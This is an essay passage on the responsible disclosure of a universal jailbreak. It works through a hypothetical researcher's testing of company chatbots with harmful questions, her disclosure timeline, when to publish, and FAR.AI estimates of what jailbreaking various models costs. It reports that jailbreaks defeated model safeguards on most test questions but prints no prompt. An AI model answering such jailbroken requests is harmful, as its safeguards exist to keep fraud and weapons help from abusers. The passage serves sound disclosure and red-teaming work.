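Suppose a graduate student finds a universal jailbreak on her own copy of an open-weight model. It gets answers to 18 of 20 questions that the model should refuse, and she suspects it also works on three companies' chatbots. Company A offers $25,000 for such jailbreaks under a confidentiality agreement. Company B has a safe harbor and a reporting address, while Company C has only a general email address.

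The researcher sends her plan to a review board before testing the chatbots. The reviewers advise her to ask each one ten moderately harmful questions, such as requests for fraudulent emails, and to let the companies test weapons questions on their own internal copies. Company A's chatbot answers eight of the ten questions, B's answers seven and C's answers nine. She then reports the jailbreak.

| Day | What happens |
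|---|---|
| 0 | She sends the full method to all four developers on the same day |
| 5 | Company A blocks her exact wording, but new wordings still work on 5 of 10 questions |
| 21 | Company A improves its filter, and new wordings fail on all 10 questions |
| 40 | Company B changes its filter with the same result |
| 45 | Services that host the open-weight model for customers add a filter |
| 50 | The open-weight developer releases a safer version, but old copies still exist |
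| 60 | Company C has sent only an automatic reply |

If she had signed Company A's agreement first, she might have been unable to warn anyone else. She probably gives up the $25,000 by reporting to everyone at once. The hosting services are easy to overlook, but they can protect people who use the open-weight model without downloading it. Transluce allows for warning both these services and developers when a flaw may affect other systems.

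Ten failed attempts out of ten do not show that Company A has solved the problem. Even if new wordings still worked 26% of the time, all ten of her attempts would fail about one time in 20. She should therefore publish the number of attempts instead of simply writing that the company fixed the flaw.

On day 60, she could keep waiting for Company C, but someone else may find the jailbreak in the meantime. If the chance of this is 1% each day, the total chance is 45% by day 60 and 70% by day 120. The 1% is a guess, but even a much lower daily chance adds up if a company never answers.

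She should therefore publish a warning on day 60 with her success rates, the dates of the fixes and a note that Company C has not responded. Company C's business customers can then add their own filters or switch to another model. Abusers will also learn that its chatbot is worth attacking, but not how to attack it. She can share the method privately with vetted researchers who want to check her results.

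If she had found an ordinary bug in Tor, she could have published the full details soon after the fix. Here she should keep the prompt private at least until Company C fixes its chatbot. After that, only the old open-weight copies would be fully exposed. People with enough skill can already weaken the safeguards on those copies through further training, so the prompt would mainly help people without that skill. Publishing it might be acceptable if the jailbreak only produced fraudulent emails. If the companies' tests show that it also works for biological weapons, she may never be able to publish it safely.

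### Companies have sales to protect

The most obvious objection to using Tor as a model is that the Tor Project sells nothing, so it loses less than an AI company would by admitting a weakness. It still has some reason to hide embarrassing flaws, because it depends on donors and on its users' trust. But its code is public, so outsiders can see what it has fixed even if it announces nothing, whereas an AI company can change a filter without anyone outside noticing.

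Companies also have to worry about lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company worried about this might prefer not to answer a report at all.

Rules for testing deployed AI models should not depend on companies' goodwill, although Tor's researchers could largely rely on the Tor Project's. An AI company should not control the review board or be able to postpone publication indefinitely. It should also have to disclose figures on reports and fixes, because a company that ignores reports is unlikely to disclose those figures voluntarily.

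Commercial pressure can also favor openness if customers can compare products. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both be jailbroken for less. Companies with strong safeguards can advertise such results, and the others have a reason to catch up. FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI before release, so its results would be more convincing if other groups found the same. AI companies can also afford enough staff to answer reports, which the Tor Project often could not.

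### Published jailbreaks help abusers

This objection is harder to answer, because someone who reads a paper about attacking Tor may still need dozens of relays or an internet provider's records to carry out the attack, while someone who reads a working jailbreak may need only an account. Murdoch released his attack code, and so did Zou's group, but AI researchers should not treat that as normal practice for jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects.

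Silence also does harm, because some abusers are already looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. They also write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If researchers keep quiet about such models, a determined abuser can still find out how weak the safeguards are without much trouble, but the models' customers won't know.

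The harm from publishing a particular prompt depends on how much work it saves an attacker. FAR.AI's figures suggest that the cheapest of its four models to jailbreak cost about $140 or less, so publishing a prompt for it would save an attacker very little money. A prompt that worked on Fable 5 in July 2026 would have saved an attacker at least $14,000 and made the skill needed to find it unnecessary. Researchers should therefore take the most care with prompts that defeat the best-protected models. They should also warn the public soonest about the models with the weakest protection.
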